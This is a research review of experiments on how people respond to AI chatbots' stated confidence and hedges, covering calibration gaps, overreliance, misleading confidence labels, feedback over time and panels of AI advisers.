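### What people assume when no doubt is stated

People judge each other's confidence partly from behaviour, such as how quickly someone answers. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people judge machines the same way. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, the participants rated how confident the person or robot seemed,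 from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices from the same data, so the robot was no faster or more accurate than the person.

Participants gave higher confidence ratings to quick choices and to correct ones. They also gave higher ratings for easier images, but only when the choice was correct. These cues are sensible, because people tend to be surer when a task is easy and their answer is right. But participants also thought the robot was more confident than the person, and later experiments found similar differences.

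| What participants watched | Confidence they saw in the machine | Confidence they saw in the person |
|---|---|---|
| A robot and a person judging images at human speed | 54 | 46 |
| A robot and a person judging images at machine speed | 64 | 52 |
| A "computer algorithm" and a person judging images | 57 | 48 |
| A "computer algorithm" and a person comparing countries' populations | 63 | 59 |
| A "computer algorithm" and a person naming emotions in faces | 70 | 70 |

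The difference disappeared for emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at reading them. To test whether beliefs about ability affect the ratings, Colombatto and Fleming had participants watch two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both then performed equally well, but participants rated the previously better one as more confident (59 versus 55). The effect was small given the 25-point difference in accuracy, so other beliefs about machines probably contributed to the larger differences in the table.

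People also took more advice from machines than from other people. In one experiment, participants made a choice, saw another from either an algorithm or a person, and could then switch. When the two choices conflicted, the odds of switching were about four times as high if the other choice came from an algorithm.

None of these experiments used a chatbot. But chatbots answer quickly, and people who believe a chatbot knows a great deal may assume it is sure of what it says. A chatbot's speed and general ability don't show whether a particular answer is right.

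A wrong answer can also replace the reader's own doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose six questions because their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to bad AI advice but don't measure how often AI advice is bad. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all missed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

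Participants could write "I don't know" or leave an answer blank. In the first four experiments, those with access to AI could choose whether to consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI answers | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
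| 1b, stored AI answers | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic advice, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in "I don't know" answers isn't proof of poor judgement. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and someone who has never noticed the turtle's colour has some reason to repeat an answer from a source that is usually right. The fall in right answers is more worrying, because it means some people gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 2, the only one that asked about confidence, participants' average confidence was 30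 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, people should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the rule, participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent. Payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also made them decline slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

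Marcoccia and colleagues counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some people who stopped declining to answer may still have felt unsure. The researchers also didn't compare wrong advice with right advice. According to IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and the experiments provided no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would have helped.

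### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's stated uncertainty can correct people's impressions of what it knows. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

The study compared two estimates of the chance that a model's answer was right. One was the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The other came from people who saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence. In the paper's illustration, the model's confidence in its answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

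Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration between these two estimates the calibration gap, and the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. A general warning could narrow the calibration gap by lowering readers' confidence in every answer, but it would not help them tell which answers are wrong. For that, they need to see more doubt expressed about wrong answers than about right ones, or find the errors themselves.

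In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions and were right 55% and 50% of the time. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions and was right 63% of the time. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. The wording changed people's estimates as intended, but longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the extra text made the answers no more accurate. A developer who softens a chatbot's wording but also makes its explanations longer could cancel some of the benefit.

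Steyvers and colleagues then used the results to examine what happens when the wording of an explanation matches the model's own confidence, expressing more doubt when that confidence is low. Both gaps narrowed: readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

This is good evidence that people can use words of doubt when the words carry information. But the researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels. If a model is highly confident in nearly all its answers, readers learn much less from wording matched to its confidence. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they probably relied on the wording more than a specialist would.

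### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change what people do as well as what they believe. They asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Of these three, one saw no hedges, one saw some answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), and one saw some answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants could also follow links to sources.

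The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. First-person hedges nevertheless made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it and more accurate in their own answers. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

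Random doubt can improve accuracy, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up with the right one. The invented figures below show how this could happen when half of the system's answers are right.

| | Agree with right answers | Agree with wrong answers | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Hedge makes readers equally wary of every answer | 60% | 60% | 50% |
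| Hedge makes readers check | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

The results of Kim and colleagues look more like the bottom row. Readers couldn't tell from the hedges which answers were wrong, so they must have used something else, such as the linked sources or their own knowledge. They became more cautious, and the hedges probably also made them somewhat more discerning by prompting them to look more closely.

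The benefit of random doubt also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 90% of its answers were right, the accuracy of the equally wary readers in the middle row would fall from 74% to 58%, because they would mostly be rejecting right answers. A system that hedged at random would therefore do more harm as it became more accurate, unless readers checked its answers well.

Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but these were weaker and not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that impersonal hedges are useless, or that the two kinds of hedge differ. If they do differ, one reason may be that "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the system, while "It's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree. A reader who thinks doctors disagree may see less point in looking further.

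In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system. Such hedges could have backfired by making the system seem more human and therefore more trustworthy. Kim and colleagues also cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that "I feel like" persuades people more than "It feels like".

### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed signals would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but the information about uncertainty varied:

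- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- Another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- The last saw the answer with individual words highlighted in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

A highlighted word doesn't always mark a doubtful fact, because the model may simply have been choosing between several words with the same meaning.

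Highlighting individual words in red to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues had not selected the uncertainty signals for accuracy, and many current models stay overconfident when they are wrong.

The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also reduced outside checking, such as web searches and visits to the links provided. People seem to have examined the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of looking for independent evidence. That account is a poor substitute when it comes from the same model as the answer.

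None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, so there is no good evidence that they made people more discerning. The word highlights made people less cautious, so the displays didn't all increase caution either. But with about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

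Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had a different effect in an earlier study cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). It reduced overreliance but also made people reject right answers more often.

### The same hedge in two languages

A hedge that works well in English may not work in translation. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to include phrases of certainty or doubt, the phrases it chose broadly matched how speakers of each language usually talk. In English, about 4% of the phrases were weak, such as "I think". In Japanese, whose speakers commonly soften what they say, 59% were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, and 18% of the answers with strong phrases were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

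To test whether Japanese users are therefore better protected, Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual people difficult geography questions in English and their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. When people routinely hedge out of politeness, a hedge is weaker evidence that they are unsure, so readers have reason to discount it. Japanese answers contained more hedges, but readers responded to them less. These effects roughly cancelled out, so Japanese and English users faced a similar risk of overreliance.

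Participants never saw the answer, so the task could measure only how cautious each phrase made them, not whether it would make them better at spotting wrong answers. The results show that the same person can respond differently to the same stated doubt, so it is risky for a company to test a hedge in English and then use a translation everywhere.

### What readers think "confidence" means

Percentages avoid some of the vagueness of words, but readers still have to work out what the number describes. Warren and colleagues, whose team included Meta employees, interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But they understood "85% confident" in very different ways:

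- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- About 85% of what the answer says is right.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer, so the user doesn't need to.

Several interviewees moved between these meanings during a single conversation. A reader who thinks that 85% of a long answer is right should expect errors in it, but one who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not look for any. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could mislead the second reader.

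Interviewees also wanted to know where a confidence rating came from. They often used the rating to decide whether to inspect the sources, not as evidence in itself. They could accept a right answer with a low rating, though they found it a little confusing. They considered a wrong answer with a high rating much worse, and one interviewee said he would probably stop using AI after seeing one.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

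Some participants saw no confidence signal, and others saw only icons for the chatbot's sources. The rest saw one of four kinds of confidence signal: a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence suggesting that experts agreed or that the reader should double-check. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

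Participants rated the accuracy of answers stated with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those stated with low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected their judgement about as much as actual correctness did, although neither affected it much. Even low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale, and an explicit "30%" did not clearly lower ratings more than the other signals did.

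Stated confidence changed the ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so low confidence made people slightly more cautious but no more discerning. Participants only rated the chatbot, and its confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right, so the experiment shows that such signals can change beliefs, not that they improve decisions. But the effects of correctness and stated confidence add together. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the difference between their ratings would have roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.3 points. If the signals had all been reversed, the difference would have disappeared. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues have directly tested how accurate and inaccurate confidence scores affect decisions.

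After collecting these ratings, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Before this feedback, the type of signal made a small difference to how much people trusted the chatbot. Trust was highest with simple labels and lowest with percentages. After the feedback, the type of signal made no detectable difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

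Trust also fell further on average after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for confident errors and suggest that cautious signals may be safer for a product. Part of the larger fall may be the loss of extra trust that high confidence had gained. Outside an experiment, nobody usually tells the user a minute later whether the answer was right, so the effect of the signal may last much longer.

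### Why the results differ

The experiments asked people to do different things, and the researchers also differed in how they assigned doubt to the answers.

| Study | Answers each person saw | What people did | How researchers assigned doubt | Main effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Several | Estimated the chance that an answer was right | By the model's confidence, in the matched comparison | More discerning |
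| Kim and colleagues | Several | Answered the question, with sources available | At random | More cautious, probably somewhat more discerning |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Eight | Answered the question, with web search available | By the model's own scores | No reliable gain in accuracy |
| Rathi and colleagues | Many, opening words only | Chose to rely on the answer or look it up | By phrase, with no full answer to judge | More cautious, but less so in Japanese |
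| Warren and colleagues | One | Rated the chatbot | Regardless of correctness | Slightly more cautious |

Wording is one likely reason for the different results. The clearest change in behaviour came from "I'm not sure, but…", which puts the doubt in the answer and attributes it to the system. Most of the signals in Warren and colleagues' experiment appeared below the answer, where people could overlook them. Some of the sentences were also hard to believe. In the physics example, the low-confidence version warned of possible disagreement "in the math world", although the calculation uses a basic law of motion. Readers who knew the law would dismiss the warning, and others would learn little from it.

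People who see many answers can also compare them. A hedge on the third answer stands out if the first two had none, but someone who sees a single "low confidence" label can't tell whether the chatbot attaches it to one answer in a hundred or to every one. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing each person only one type of signal may explain the small differences between types. Regular users of a real chatbot could compare more answers, but they might also start to ignore the labels over time.

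Higher stakes don't necessarily make people pay more attention to stated doubt. Participants in the large experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics answers, but high and low confidence had about the same effect on all three. In the film experiments, small payments made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, which suggests people can be more careful when they have a reason to be. But nobody in any of these studies was deciding whether to take a drug themselves.

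Finally, stated uncertainty may change people's confidence in an answer without changing what they do. Suppose someone checks any answer they think is less than 70% likely to be right. A label that lowers their estimate from 75% to 65% will make them check, but one that lowers it from 95% to 85% won't. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the diagram made people less sure of their answers but also less likely to look for outside evidence. If the experiment had measured only confidence, the diagram would have seemed to work as a warning.

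## What accurate and misleading confidence signals do to decisions

Researchers have tested whether confidence signals improve people's decisions as well as their beliefs. They controlled how closely an AI's stated confidence matched the accuracy of its answers, then observed what people decided.

### Labels that fit the advice and labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence and was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% unaided, so the advice was worth considering.

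The confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was misleading.

The 2-point figure combines overconfident wrong advice with underconfident right advice. Fregosi and colleagues also used odds ratios to measure the resulting mistakes separately. A ratio above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

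| Mistake | When the label fitted | When the label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 (low confidence) | 0.46 (high confidence) |
| Staying with a wrong answer after right advice | 0.54 (high confidence) | 6.29 (low confidence) |

High confidence in wrong advice roughly tripled the ratio in the top row, but most people who had started with the right answer still kept it. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong. Low confidence in right advice can therefore do users a lot of harm, which an experiment that measures only overreliance will miss.

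Every piece of advice had a confidence label, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading label is worse than none. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the result. The labels were misleading almost as often as they were accurate, which gave people little reason to trust them, but they still clearly influenced decisions. Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). The ratings differed much less between accurately labelled and misleadingly labelled advice (2.21 against 2.09).

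### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Confidence can also be slightly too high or too low on average, which is harder to notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

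After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during the practice photos how well calibrated the AI was, whether each of their own answers was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly afterward. Everyone in both experiments then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

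| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, without help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, without help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people lost about two fifths of the benefit of the AI's advice when its average confidence was off by 10 points. Help hardly changed this. When the AI was overconfident, people who had help followed wrong advice less often (32% of the time rather than 41%) but disregarded right advice more often (80% rather than 73%).

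People also lost trust in the AI's accuracy, although it was the same in every group. They could in principle have subtracted ten points from every confidence figure and used the advice as before. The warning may have encouraged this loss of trust, because its example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. But people with the underconfident AI read an equally exaggerated example in its favour, and their use of its advice didn't rise significantly.

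Li and colleagues gave the warning and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, if a company knows its model overstates confidence by ten points, correcting the figures would probably help users more than publishing a warning.

### Hedges placed on errors and hedges placed by the model

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly targeted hedges with hedges that a model could produce itself. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a human describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, picks it from 24 similar ones and places it. The human can see the target pattern but not the available pieces or the AI's board. A description such as "the pink piece" might fit several pieces, and the AI's reply often just repeated the description.

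For the experiment, 210 people took the human player's position. They read a recorded conversation up to one of the AI's replies, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

- the AI's original message
- the same message with a precise description of the piece it had placed
- that description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
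- that description, plus a hedge wherever the model's own estimate of its uncertainty passed a threshold
- the original message with a view of the AI's board.

Only about 36% of the moves were right. The last column below, calculated from that figure, shows how often people would accept a right move or decline a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Suitable responses |
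|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description and hedges placed on errors | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Even without expressing doubt, a precise description helped considerably, because people could compare the piece described with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to errors worked about as well as letting people see the board.

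Acceptance of the wrong moves that received these targeted hedges fell to 34%, from 59% with the description alone, while acceptance of right moves barely changed. But placing hedges this way requires already knowing which moves are wrong.

The model's own hedges marked 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues treat this large drop as descriptive because the group is so small.

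The hedges' precision of 69% was only slightly better than chance, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong and random hedges would have been about 64% precise. On the moves in this study, the model's stated belief in its choice had an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. The result therefore shows the harm from a nearly uninformative signal, but it doesn't show that hedges would fail with the better signals that some models produce on factual questions.

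The harm from the model's own hedges would grow with the AI's accuracy, as it would with hedges placed at random. If 80% of the moves were right and people accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates as before, they would respond suitably 71% of the time with the description alone and 58% of the time with the model's hedges added.

A missing hedge could also mislead people if they take it as a sign that an answer is safe. When the model placed the hedges, acceptance of the errors it failed to mark rose from 56% to 62%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers placed hedges only on errors, acceptance of the unmarked errors fell from 51% to 37%, so the evidence for false reassurance is weak. Seeing some hedged moves may have made people more careful about the others, since the unmarked errors sounded less confident to them than before. But hedges were common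 in this experiment, and their absence might reassure people more in a product that rarely uses them.

### When people underuse accurate probabilities

Even an accurate signal helps little if people give it too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to classify statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. They explained this to participants, paid them for accuracy, let them search the web and showed them the right answer after each statement.

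In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement and got 73.5% right. They would have got 73.3% right by simply following the AI. People did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

A second stage, with different participants, compared several ways of dividing the work.

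| Who decided, and what people saw | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people without its probability otherwise | 74.7% |

Showing people the AI's probability helped, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as giving the exact figure. But once the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added almost nothing. From a figure near 50%, people learn that they should look elsewhere, but they get little help in finding the answer.

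Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underuse mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. When the AI's information and a person's own evidence are independent given the truth, the correct way to combine them is

combined odds = AI's odds × strength of the person's evidence.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. A web search then turns up evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false. The combined odds are 9 to 3, so the statement is still 75% likely to be true. Someone who thinks the evidence is 20 times as likely, not three, gets odds of 9 to 20, or 31%, and rejects the statement. This person has given the AI's figure its full weight but badly overrated the evidence.

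Participants' own estimates fit this explanation. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. However, the researchers had to make extra assumptions about how people form beliefs to separate overconfidence from distrust, and they had not planned that part of the analysis in advance.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 50%. This is partly sensible because a calibrated AI's most confident answers need the least checking. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information. With an overconfident model, the same habit would lead people to check least where its confidence was most misleading.

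### Why some studies find overreliance

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people accepted most of an AI's wrong answers, partly because researchers studied different kinds of answers. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was almost always wrong, so accepting its advice nearly always counted as overreliance. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence was accurate, so ignoring a confident answer was usually a mistake. The same people can make both mistakes, as they did in the logic puzzles.

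People's confidence in their own answers also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence before seeing conflicting advice was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Someone who barely remembers a film has less basis for questioning a chatbot's answer than someone who has just searched the web.

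Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. A chatbot that sounds sure could therefore make users surer of their own judgement as well as of its answers.

Stated confidence doesn't always affect behaviour much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that it was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers, and that its effect depended on the quality of the AI's explanation. Stated confidence also helps less when people have no better alternative to the AI's answer. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence advice more often, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so rejecting its low-confidence advice didn't lead them to the right answer.

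If people underuse accurate advice, exaggerating how confident the AI appears might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that an AI that appeared more confident than it should could improve people's accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also reports that people became more confident in their final decisions. Accurate confidence is therefore not always best for decisions, but building a product on exaggerated confidence is risky because it also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Agarwal and colleagues add that any benefit may wear off as people learn that the figures are inflated.

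### Learning from feedback

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after people catch an AI being confidently wrong. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

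Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. In some groups, after the first ten rounds, it gave several wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal. Earnings in the table below are totals from round 19 onwards, and the other figures cover the rounds after the 40th.

| Confident errors in a row | Later earnings | Average bet | Judgements that were right |
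|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

People who saw the AI make five confident errors earned almost a quarter less afterwards than people who saw none. By the final rounds, they could judge the AI's answers nearly as well as the other group, but they still bet less. Their caution made sense at first, because nobody had told them that the AI was back to normal, but it reduced their earnings once the AI's stated confidence was reliable again.

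Five correct answers given with very low confidence reduced bets less than five confident errors did, so people may be more forgiving of needless doubt. But earnings fell almost as much, from 5.2 cents a round to 4.2, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors.

People can learn to correct for confidence signals that are wrong in a consistent way. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested AI confidence that was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Participants improved steadily in every condition. The researchers' explanation is that people adjust both their baseline trust, which affects how far they believe every answer, and their sensitivity to differences in stated confidence. To use a reversed signal, people have to start treating high confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

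This result is more encouraging than that of the city-photo experiment, where ten practice rounds with feedback and an explicit warning didn't improve decisions. The feedback there stopped before the main task, so people had no chance to correct an overreaction. But continuing feedback isn't always enough. The fact-checkers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw the correct answer after every statement and still gave their own evidence too much weight.

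None of these studies measured how often ordinary users find out whether an AI's answer was right. Li and colleagues gave no feedback in their main task because they considered that typical of real use. How often users find out probably varies a great deal. They can see within seconds that computer code doesn't run, but may never learn that a date is wrong.

Occasional feedback teaches people slowly. Suppose a chatbot claims 80% confidence in each answer but is right only 70% of the time. After n checked answers, the standard error of its observed accuracy is

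√(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

A user would need to learn the truth about roughly 84 answers for the 10-point gap to be twice the standard error. If they learned it for one answer in 20, they would need to ask about 1,700 questions, and remember the results, to detect the overconfidence that most of Li and colleagues' participants missed. They might have to start again if the company updated the model in the meantime.

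## What people learn from several models or from a debate

Someone who asks two chatbots the same question may get conflicting answers, and so have a reason to doubt them without keeping a record of past answers. But the user has to notice the conflict and decide which answer to believe. Researchers have tested how people handle side-by-side answers from AI advisers and debates between AI systems.

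### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people for an experiment in Japanese. Each person made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Participants first answered alone, then read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then gave a final answer.

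Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether a person is over a certain age. The researchers kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o then turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Unlike rival chatbots, the advisers were therefore equally accurate and had their explanations written by the same model.

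Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. The comparison of panel sizes used 260 of the participants.

| Prediction | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (average accuracy) | 70.6% | 73.7% | Not significantly different from one |
| Dating (median accuracy) | 64% | 68% | Not significantly different from one |
| Reoffending | No significant effect of panel size | | |

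Where a third opinion helped, it added about two right answers in 50. Five advisers did no better than three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the trees advising on a given task were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. People also didn't always follow the majority.

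The other 88 participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy did not differ from that of people who saw three plain advisers.

### Agreement, dissent and near-even splits

The table below shows how often people switched to the advice when their own first answer differed from it. With five advisers, "the advice" means the majority's answer.

| Prediction | One adviser | Five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
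|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the panels were more accurate when they agreed. But unanimity also made people give up right answers. In the income task, people who had the right answer kept it only 20% of the time when all five advisers disagreed with them, compared with 68% when three of the five did.

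Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform. People did switch their answers less often when one adviser dissented, though the difference wasn't significant in the income task. But in the reoffending task, the dissenter seems to have made people more stubborn rather than better at judging advice. The rate at which they adopted right advice fell from 68% to 35%, and they weren't noticeably better at resisting wrong advice. In cases where they had first disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy fell from 67% to 37%.

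The three-to-two split is harder to interpret. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. One adviser's answer then has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. A three-to-two majority has the same odds, because two votes on each side cancel out. A four-to-one majority has odds of about 13 to 1, and a unanimous panel about 69 to 1.

People should therefore have treated a three-to-two majority much like a single adviser, but in every task they followed it less. That may have been partly justified, because the cases that divided the trees were probably harder. Still, people seem to have given more weight to an objection they could see than to the possible objections a single adviser left out. Their accuracy didn't improve after a three-to-two split in any of the tasks.

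Confidence depended on the level of agreement. On a scale from 0 to 6, it rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points after unanimous advice. After a three-to-two split, it fell by 0.6 points for income and 0.4 for reoffending, and did not clearly change for dating.

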